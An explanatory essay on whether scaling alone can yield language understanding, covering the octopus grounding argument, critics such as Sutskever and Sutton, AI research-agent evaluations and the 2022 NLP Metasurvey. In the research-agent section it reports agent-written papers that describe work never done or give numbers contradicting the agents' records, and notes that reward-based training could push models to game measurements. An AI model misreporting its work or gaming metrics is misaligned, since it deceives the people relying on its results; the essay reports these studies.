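Code interpreters and the Lean proof assistant existed well before mid-2022, so a supporter can count their use as scale in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

### The octopus argument

An interpreter also gives a model a connection that program text alone does not provide, between a program and what the program does. The argument about grounding is about such connections.

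Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gives a plausible reply, "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what A's words stand for and cannot help.

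The reasoning behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate by it.
2. The training data of a language model contains only form, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each join an expression to a communicative intent, and understanding as getting from the expression to the intent. Their argument doesn't depend on the amount of text, since the octopus in their thought experiment can listen for as long as it likes. If the argument is correct, scale in the narrow sense can never produce understanding.

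Bender and Koller support the third premise with a cleaner example, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They acknowledge that this request is unfair, because the training data leaves out what the programs do.

They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. These findings are good evidence about children, but much weaker evidence about what a very different learner could learn from trillions of tokens.

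Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's replies must eventually diverge from those of somebody who understands, because people keep forming new intentions about a changing world. In 2019 they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they have usually learned from more than text alone, so their success doesn't directly refute the prediction.

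### Which premise the replies deny

Piantadosi and Hill reject the premise that meaning consists in a relation to something outside language. They take the octopus's problem to be a lack of reference, the link between a word and the object it names, and reply that reference does not determine meaning. People understand "justice" although it names no object they could point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" although nobody has come across one. A postage stamp could be a piece of glass, an electronic tag, or a scent that intelligent ants leave on their letters. People would recognise all of these as stamps because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this theory, called conceptual role, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and text can teach those relations. The octopus would then lack part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what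 one looks like, but have other parts.

The disagreement can easily become one about definitions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning rules out understanding in any system that handles only form. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, which makes partial understanding easy to grant. Their reply is less complete against Bender and Koller's actual definition, which concerns intent. On intent, they argue that language models have structured internal states that their words express, and that the models probably plan implicitly.

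Another reply is that reference requires a relation to something outside language, but not personal contact with it. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in much the same way from the people who wrote their training text. This challenges the third premise, because the text would then carry a link to the world that the octopus's statistics do not reveal.

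Studies of internal world models provide evidence against the same premise. According to the survey, Pavlick thinks researchers should settle the question by examining what models represent, not by thought experiment alone. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained on text recovered key features of the geometry of colour, and other work in which models tracked objects and situations through a text. They explain these results by describing text as a projection of human thought, somewhat as the moon's movements are an effect of gravity from which people can work out a theory of it.

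Relations among words might still not determine what the words refer to. If hues formed a perfectly symmetrical circle, someone who knew only which colours lie next to which could rotate all the names by the same amount and never notice. A few labelled samples would settle which name belongs to which colour. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study that similarly found that language models needed only a few grounded examples to align their own structure with the real one. If that holds widely, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could have a nearly correct concept of a coconut before seeing one, and would need only a few grounded examples to complete it. Bender and Koller could accept this, because they argued that grounding is what training on text alone lacks.

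The second premise is false of models trained on images and actions, so the argument is not refuted but applies to fewer systems. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, describing the grounding problem as encouragement to combine language models with other kinds of data and not as a "killing argument". Bender and Koller had already excluded such systems from their argument. They also conceded that unit tests, which pair a program with its expected output, provide partial grounding to a learner that can interpret them. Reinforcement learning in a code sandbox provides far more of this grounding, so the Java example no longer describes how companies train their coding models. Such grounding may come from scaling established methods in the broad sense, but it does not come from adding more of the same text.

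Bender and Koller considered a possible counterexample to their conclusion. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate bodies of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender can say the same about any task that a text-only model masters. This reply preserves the argument about meaning, but the argument then no longer identifies a practical language task that scaling will fail to solve.

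## The case that scale needs new learning methods

Some researchers agree with enthusiasts for scale that general learning methods will beat hand-built grammar and logic, but they don't think anyone has found a good enough method yet. Several of them built the systems that provided the original evidence for scale. They complain that language models need far too much data, stop learning when their training ends, and improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

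### From scaling back to research

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever was arguing that a network that predicts text well enough learns a model of the world. By the time he spoke to the Dwarkesh Podcast again in November 2025, he had left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and concluded that the field was returning to an age of research. He said companies scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2025 because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But the data is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

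In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that the problem is the source of the data. They think imitating people can make a model competent at many things but probably not superhuman, because existing text can't contain a proof that nobody has found. They add that an improving model soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

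Sutton's criticism of language models is harsher. After interviewing him in September 2025, the host of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarized his argument as being that language models can't learn on the job, and that no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture that can. By 2026 Sutton was saying that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that synthetic data is "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. That July he and Javed, his former student, launched Oak Lab to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Silver has also left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

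In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed building systems around a world model, a part that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. The system can then try out several plans in the model before acting on one. The model predicts an abstract summary of the next situation instead of every pixel, because most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant.

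Sutton also wants world models to make abstract predictions. In a July 2026 talk reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said that treating world models as low-level physics simulators was extremely narrow, and that a model should answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" According to 金 (2026) in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he told reporters the same day that LeCun's new company was one of several founded the year before to pursue learning from experience.

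Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has remained more optimistic about scaling. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that developers should push scaling to the maximum because it would be at least a key component of general AI and might be all of it. But he thought one or two further breakthroughs would probably be necessary.

### How much text a learner needs

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, and an English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the ratio is roughly

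(45 × 10¹² × 0.75) ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 340,000

The comparison is a little unfair because the model also learned programming, many languages and far more facts than any child knows. Children also learn from more than words. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. But blind children learn to talk fluently, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

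Sutskever worries more about how little models learn from their data than about the quantity of data. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. That could explain why a model can score highly on hard tests yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

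The BabyLM challenge tests how far better methods can reduce the need for data. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. The organisers supply text that includes speech to children, subtitles and children's books. They score each model on short tests of language understanding and on grammar, for example by checking whether it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

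Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, reported that the winning entries, which used a modified version of BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn by training on simple text first, mostly without success. In the second round, a hybrid that learned both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one performed best. No entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' baselines, which counts slightly against the view that grounding makes language easier to learn.

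These results show that language models can learn grammar from a few orders of magnitude less text than large models usually train on. The challenge doesn't test the knowledge and long reasoning that people now expect from a language model. The results are also mixed evidence for new methods. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong relationship between the compute entrants used and their models' average scores. Some of the apparent data efficiency came from training on the same words many more times. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

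Dario Amodei answers the comparison with children differently. In his February 2026 interview, he suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A child is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers, so some of those trillions of tokens make up for that difference.

Sutskever accepted this argument for vision and movement but had less faith in it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argued, they probably just have a better learning method. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution supplied the relevant *knowledge*. But evolution could have supplied the better learning method, and the question is then whether more pretraining would produce one too.

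A supporter of scaling can also accept the whole comparison but question whether it matters. The 2022 survey statement was about whether problems would get solved, and a model that needs 340,000 times as much text as a child can still solve them if that much text exists, as it largely does for English and popular programming languages. This argument is much weaker where data is scarce or slow to collect, as in a language with few written texts, a company's undocumented procedures, or a science in which each experiment takes a month.

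### Learning after training ends

A language model's parameters stay the same after training, so it starts each new conversation with no memory of the last unless other software supplies one. An employee, by contrast, can usually avoid repeating a mistake made the day before. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from a single stream of experience over years. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adapt its advice to what had worked. Sutskever similarly pictures a superintelligence as a very bright 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn to be a doctor or a programmer. On this view, even humans are not general intelligences in the sense of knowing how to do everything, because they rely on learning as they go.

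If a developer keeps training a model on new data, the changes can damage what it learned earlier, because the same parameters serve many purposes. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train for a very long time on changing data can also lose some of their ability to learn anything new. Sutton and colleagues designed an algorithm for this second problem, called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a small number of the network's least useful units to random values so that some capacity is always spare. Sutton now says that ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable". Nobody has yet shown this in a trillion-parameter language model, which Oak Lab hopes to build.

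Supporters of scaling reply that a model can learn from its prompt without changing its parameters, as GPT-3 did. In the same interview, Amodei pointed out that a context of a million tokens is days' worth of reading for a person, and thought that continual learning might not be a barrier. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's essay counts adapting in context as a form of learning from experience, so they can't reject this reply by definition.

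Whether a long context is enough depends on the job. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, so a working year of 2,000 hours would fill the context 40 times. A model can keep notes and discard the rest, but it has to predict what will matter later. Notes work well for retaining a client's preferences but poorly for a skill such as editing, which is hard to put into words. Companies can also retrain their models every few months on records of past work, which would be a slow and expensive form of continual learning using methods they already have.

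If a model could learn by updating its parameters, copies of it could do different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned, which human employees cannot do. Sutskever's interviewer suggested that this ability alone might produce something close to superintelligence.

### Work that has no answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a score. For a program or a formal proof, a computer can often supply one in seconds, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research question was worth asking. Developers can pay experts to rate a model's answers, but Silver and Sutton argue that the model then can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would reward measurable consequences instead, such as a user's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, and let users' feedback adjust how the system combines these signals. This would let developers train models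 on many more tasks. It would also encourage models to improve the measurements without improving what they are meant to track, and the value of a scientific idea may take years to become measurable.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check, where progress has been rapid, and on open-ended tasks. They base this mainly on an experiment in AI research.

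For that experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting failures in a type of neural network. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's papers and gave them overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

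The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions similar to the human authors' but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Their own automated reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

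Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. An outside expert quoted in 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, objected that the software around the model had too few guardrails and said a stricter design would fix some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures recurred. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one setup caused them, though a better setup might still help. The researchers themselves disagree about the cause. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they had become locked into an early conclusion and couldn't make use of criticism.

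A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, starting from unpublished ideas by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. However, developers could write automatic checks for many of these failures and train agents to pass them.

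The evidence for a "chasm" is stronger than the evidence that it is "growing". These are first measurements, and showing growth would require running the same open-ended test on several generations of models. The agents may also be failing for reasons other than the missing answer key. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their success numerically and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human invention's improvement. They seem to find it hard to come up with new ideas even when the ideas are easy to check.

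Agents also sometimes succeed at long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same evaluation project as the two-paper study, describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The task took persistence but not much originality, and Apple's approval gave it a clear end point.

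### When a missing method counts as new

Everyone in this group rejects scale alone in the narrow sense, but it is harder to say whether they reject it in the broad sense, with mid-2022 as the date. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a sufficient foundation. Several of the algorithms they recommend are decades old, including methods for estimating future rewards and for planning with a learned model of the world.

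Sutskever illustrates the problem with reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives any score. A value function estimates along the way whether the model is doing well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he also said that anything they can do is possible without them, only more slowly. That concession helps the case for scale, because more compute can make up for a slow method. Sutskever also found it ambiguous whether switching to a more productive way of training should count as scaling or "just using your resources".

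His claim about generalisation is a more serious challenge, because he doesn't think more compute will fix the problem. But he declined to describe the principle he has in mind, saying companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so outsiders can't judge whether it is new. Sutton has been more open about his proposed design, called OaK, in which an agent sets its own sub-problems and learns a skill for solving each one. He acknowledged in July 2026 that nobody can build it yet. If language problems turn out to need OaK, the claim that scale alone is enough will be false in the broad sense as well.

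Experiments could distinguish between the two views without settling what to call each method. To test data efficiency, researchers could train models on a fixed 100 million words, using methods from before mid-2022, and increase only the compute. If scores levelled off well below those of a 13-year-old, that would favour Sutskever's view. To test continual learning, researchers could give two copies of a model the same job for a year. One would have a long context and notes, while the other's parameters would keep changing. They could then see whether the second copy increasingly outperformed the first.

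A developer could test whether training on checkable tasks transfers to open-ended work by training successive models on more and more of those tasks, changing nothing else, and having experts grade each model's answers to new research questions. If the grades rose steadily, more time and money would close the gap. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results will show whether the grades are changing but not why, because those models differ from Opus 4.8 in method as well as in scale.

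## The 2022 survey of NLP researchers

The prominence of Sutton, Marcus, Bender and Amodei is a poor guide to how many researchers agree with each of them. At least within NLP, the best evidence of agreement is still the NLP Community Metasurvey, the source of the 17 percent figure.

Michael and colleagues ran the 2022 survey after researchers had spent two years arguing about whether language models understood anything and whether they were getting too big. In an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), several people recalled feeling they had to be for or against the models, and Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India left Twitter because of the stress. Michael and colleagues suspected that researchers were wrong about what others in the field believed, since invited talks and social media amplify the views of people who are already prominent. They took their design from the PhilPapers Surveys,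 in which philosophers report their own views and also guess what other philosophers think.

### Two answers to every statement

The survey had 32 statements in six groups. Respondents used a four-point scale with no neutral option and were instructed to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly. Those who couldn't pick a side could mark the statement as ill-posed, say they didn't know enough, or decline to answer. On each statement, fewer than a fifth of respondents chose one of these three options, and the published percentages exclude them.

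The percentages also count weak agreement as agreement, which can hide a lot of hesitation. For example, 30 percent expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by half within ten years, but only 7 percent chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree".

After each group of statements, respondents estimated what share of the target population would agree with each one, choosing from five bands (0–20 percent, 20–40 percent and so on). The target population was everyone with at least two papers in the preceding three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target population. They made up about 5 percent of it, and all the results below come from them.

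Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, by email to ACL members, in Slack channels, and with flyers and stickers at ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also wrote personally to some of the most prolific authors and gave $10 to charity for each response.

### Few thought scale was enough

The table lists the statements most relevant to the dispute over scale, and the one on other disciplines. The last column is actual minus predicted agreement, in percentage points.

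| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will practically solve any important problem | 17% | 47% | −30 |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Strong expert-designed inductive biases will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 37% | +14 |
| One of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | +19 |
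| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% | +2 |
| A model also trained on, for example, images or actions could do so | 67% | 60% | +7 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | +14 |
| NLP should give more priority to insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% | +29 |

Of the 32 statements, the one on scaling had the lowest agreement and the largest gap between actual and predicted agreement. Respondents also underestimated support for the rival views. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post about the results, one of the organisers was struck by the optimism about linguistics and cognitive science, because the most-cited systems of 2022 clearly didn't draw on recent results from either field.

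At least roughly a third of respondents rejected both the scaling statement and the view that linguistic structure would be necessary, since about 83 percent disagreed with the first and only 50 percent agreed with the second. Some of them may have wanted new learning methods, as Sutskever now does, but the survey had no statement about that. By the same arithmetic, at least a third thought a text-only model could understand language but disagreed with the scaling statement.

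In a separate question, respondents predicted where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. Problem formulation and task design, or new ways of stating what a system should do, came first with 33 percent. Hardware and data scaling came second with 27 percent. Improved algorithms and better ways of obtaining and labelling data each got just under a fifth. More people therefore expected scaling to be the biggest source of progress than expected it to be enough on its own. These results are consistent, because a person can believe that scaling will do more for the field than anything else and still doubt that it will solve every important problem.

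Respondents misjudged their colleagues here too. They expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer, and only 12 percent put problem formulation first. A fifth of respondents had originally ranked "other" as the most popular answer, although only 3 percent of people chose it. Michael and colleagues assumed these respondents had filled in the ranking backwards, and reversed their rankings before calculating these results.

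### One dimension of opinion among many

To find out which opinions go together, Michael and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two sets of answers rank the same people. A value of +1 means the rankings match perfectly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship.

Respondents who thought text-only models could understand language were somewhat more likely to agree that scaling was enough (+0.30). They were less likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38) or that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35). The belief that the field focused too much on scale correlated with the view that private firms have too much influence over the field (+0.43, the strongest correlation between statements from different groups) and with concern about the carbon footprint of training (+0.38). Some of the 72 percent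 who held that belief may therefore have been objecting to who controls the research or to its carbon emissions, rather than doubting that scaling will work.

These correlations are all weak to moderate. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of variation two answers have in common, which is 9 percent for a correlation of +0.30.

Michael and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of answers that vary together. They coded "disagree" as −1, "weakly disagree" as −0.5, "weakly agree" as 0.5 and "agree" as 1, with 0 for people who took no side. With the demographic answers added, each respondent became a list of 101 numbers. The analysis finds the weighted sum of those numbers on which people differ most, then the next such sum unrelated to the first, and so on. These were the largest weights in the first component:

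| Statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Text-only models could understand language | +0.36 |
| Models trained on more than text could understand language | +0.29 |
| Carbon footprint is a major concern | −0.29 |
| There is too much focus on scale | −0.28 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | −0.26 |

Someone who fully agreed with the first two statements and fully disagreed with the other three would get 1.48 points from these five, and someone with the opposite opinions would get −1.48. Michael and colleagues informally named this component "scaling maximalism". It accounted for 11.7 percent of the variance, more than twice as much as the next component.

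The name fits the component only loosely. The component mainly captures general optimism or pessimism about language models. The statement that scaling is enough isn't among its five largest weights, probably in part because most people gave similar answers to it and the analysis measures differences between answers. The component explains only 12 percent of the variance, and it took 34 components to explain 80 percent. If the field had consisted of two opposing camps, the first component would have explained far more. A person's views on carbon emissions or on whether language models understand language are only a weak clue to whether that person thinks scale is enough.

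### How much of the gap is guesswork

Michael and colleagues concluded that far fewer NLP researchers accept Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* than researchers in the field think. The size of the gap depends partly on how they scored the predictions. They counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, so 0–20 percent became 10 percent. The average would be 50 percent if everyone picked a band at random, or if everyone was unsure and picked the middle band, 40–60 percent. An average prediction of 47 percent is therefore close to what people with no idea would produce.

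The selection of statements made this worse. Michael and colleagues looked for issues on which researchers publicly disagreed, and according to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, people who tested early versions pushed for wording that seemed controversial. People tend to predict about 50 percent agreement with a statement that sounds controversial, so if hardly anyone agrees with it, the gap between predicted and actual agreement is large.

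Individual predictions also seem to have been poor. In the original report, Michael and colleagues found that the 5 percent of respondents who were completely confident did worst, missing by 20.9 percentage points on average, while those who were only slightly confident did best, missing by 18.5. Somebody who chose 40–60 percent for all 32 statements would have missed by about 16.6 points.

Averaged over everyone, the predictions were better than that suggests. Leaving out the scaling statement and fitting a straight line to the other 31 gives

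predicted agreement ≈ 21 + 0.5 × actual agreement

People collectively knew which views were more popular but underestimated the differences by about half. Pure guesswork would have produced a flat line at 50, while accurate predictions would have equalled actual agreement. For a view that 17 percent of people hold, the line gives a prediction of about 30 percent. The general tendency to predict values too close to 50 percent therefore explains 13 points of the 30-point gap between predicted and actual agreement, and the other 17 need another explanation.

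The statements with the least agreement show how unusual this is:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted | Expected from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 17% | 47% | 30% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | 34% |
| Funding and jobs will halve within 10 years | 30% | 38% | 36% |
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | 39% |
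| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% | 39% |
| Most recent work on model architectures is on the wrong track | 37% | 38% | 40% |

Predictions for the 31 other statements typically fell within about seven points of the line, and the scaling statement is the furthest from it. The figure of 30 is approximate because no other statement had less than 25 percent agreement, so the line had to be extended slightly to reach 17 percent. Respondents didn't predict close to 50 percent for every unpopular view. Their predictions for the statements on catastrophe and on architectures were within two points of actual agreement. The two views whose support they overestimated most both expressed confidence that more data or better-performing models would be enough.

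The comparison also separates two gaps of nearly equal size. Support for insights from other disciplines was 82 percent, against a predicted 53 percent. That 29-point gap is one point short of the largest. But the line would give a prediction of 62 percent for a view with that much support, so only nine points of the gap are unusual.

The cause of the remaining 17 points is harder to establish. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of very large models such as Google's PaLM, published that spring, gave a false impression of what most researchers thought. Respondents may also have pictured more colleagues from industry than actually took part. Or they may have read the statement strictly when answering for themselves, rejecting it because of the word "any", but thought of a looser slogan about scale when predicting others' answers. Michael and colleagues argue that vague wording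 should affect both answers equally. That seems too generous, because people notice qualifications more easily in their own opinions than in other people's.

Some researchers treat a gap like this as evidence about who is right. Under a rule called "surprisingly popular" selection, the best answer is the one that gets more support than people predicted, because those who know an obscure fact usually also know that most people don't. Here that answer is that scale isn't enough, which got 83 percent support compared with a predicted 53 percent. The rule works well for factual questions that only a few people can answer, but it deserves little weight here. Michael and colleagues note that its record on predicting the future is more mixed, and they don't treat it as showing the truth in this case. It would also favour the claim that explicit linguistic structure is necessary, which has little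 support from the experiments that looked for grammar inside models trained on English.

### Could most researchers have agreed after all?

If the 327 respondents were a random sample, and nearly all of them took a side, the 95 percent margin of error on the scaling figure would be

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points either way. The true figure would probably be between 13 and 21 percent. But the respondents chose to take part, and the formula doesn't account for the ways in which they differed from people who didn't.

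The survey overrepresented people living in the United States, who made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of ACL members. People in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members, and extra efforts to recruit in China had little effect. Among respondents, 73 percent worked in academia and 22 percent in industry, and 41 percent were faculty or senior managers. About three quarters followed NLP discussions on Twitter, and 37 percent of all respondents had heard of the survey there.

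Michael and colleagues did not reweight the answers because they didn't know the make-up of the eligible population, and ACL members are only a proxy for it. They also had too few respondents from some regions, and the roughly 26 from Asia and the Pacific may not have been typical of researchers there.

The published correlations nevertheless roughly limit how much these imbalances could matter. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between belonging to a demographic group and agreeing with a statement. The weakest of the ten is 0.19, and the scaling statement isn't on the list, so no group's correlation with it can be much stronger than that. If one treats the answers as yes or no, a correlation of 0.19 allows a gap of about 17 percentage points between industry and everyone else, for example 30 percent agreement in industry and 13 percent elsewhere. With those figures,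 even if half of all eligible authors worked in industry, overall agreement would be about 22 percent.

Cutting the American share of respondents from 58 to 35 percent could change the result by about three points, probably downwards. Respondents in the United States were about twice as likely as those in Europe to think text-only models could understand language (61 against 31 percent), and people who think so also tend to have more confidence in scaling. The same limit of 0.19 applies to Twitter use and to how people heard of the survey, so the 21 percent who heard of it through the email to ACL members, the closest thing to a neutral invitation, can't have answered very differently from the rest.

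None of this covers people who ignored every invitation, and they are 95 percent of the population. To see what it would take for a majority of all eligible authors to agree, let x be the share of the 5,996 others who would have agreed:

0.17 × 327 + x × 5,996 = 6,323 ÷ 2

The solution is x ≈ 0.52. Because respondents are such a small part of the total, a bare majority of nonrespondents would be sufficient. This is implausible because nonrespondents would have to be three times as likely to agree as respondents, a difference of 35 points. That is larger than any difference between demographic groups that Michael and colleagues describe, including the 30 points between Americans and Europeans on understanding. The survey would also have to have put off believers in scale far more than doubters, through many different channels, and there is no sign that it did.

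The true figure could be 25 or even 30 percent, but a majority is very unlikely, at least among the survey's target population of authors at NLP conferences. Sam Bowman, one of the survey's organisers, recalled in the Quanta Magazine history that the companies doing the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP. Anyone at OpenAI who hadn't published at those conferences was ineligible. The 17 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of opinion in a scholarly community, but weak evidence of what the people building the largest models thought.

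### No repeat since ChatGPT

The survey closed in June 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Respondents had had two years to see what GPT-3 could do, but ChatGPT still changed the field's mood almost at once. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, had read the survey at his first conference and thought its authors sounded "like nutcases". Before ChatGPT came out, he dismissed the people who believed that scaling would lead to general intelligence.

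These are memories from a group of 19 interviewees, and they don't show how many people would now answer the scaling question differently. Opinion could have moved in either direction. In the final version of their paper, published in July 2023, Michael and colleagues noted that more training data had brought further gains, but that the best models also used techniques developed since the survey. A researcher could be far more impressed by language models than in 2022 and, because of those new techniques, just as sure that scaling up the techniques of 2022 would not have been enough.

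Nobody seems to have asked NLP researchers about the same statement again. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 researchers, compares its size with that of five recent surveys of the NLP community, which had between 135 and 327 respondents. The Metasurvey is the largest of the five, and the list includes no second edition. A repeat would not be especially hard to run. Thomson et al. (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, gave an identical survey to 149 NLP and machine-learning researchers in 2022 and to another 149 in 2024, though it was about whether researchers can reproduce one another's results.

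*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a follow-up. It used some of the Metasurvey's methods and collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent of respondents agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent. More than half thought these systems lacked reasoning (59 percent), adaptability (55 percent) and generalisation (54 percent), the three qualities that respondents most often considered part of intelligence. Respondents were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology.

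The difference between the 29 percent and the earlier 17 percent doesn't show that enthusiasm had grown, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Højer and colleagues also recruited neuroscientists, linguists and cognitive scientists, and they asked about the intelligence of existing systems. Someone can deny that these systems are intelligent and still expect scale to solve every practical problem. The results do suggest that most researchers were still not enthusiasts two years after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a broader group about scaling itself, but in relation to general AI instead of NLP.

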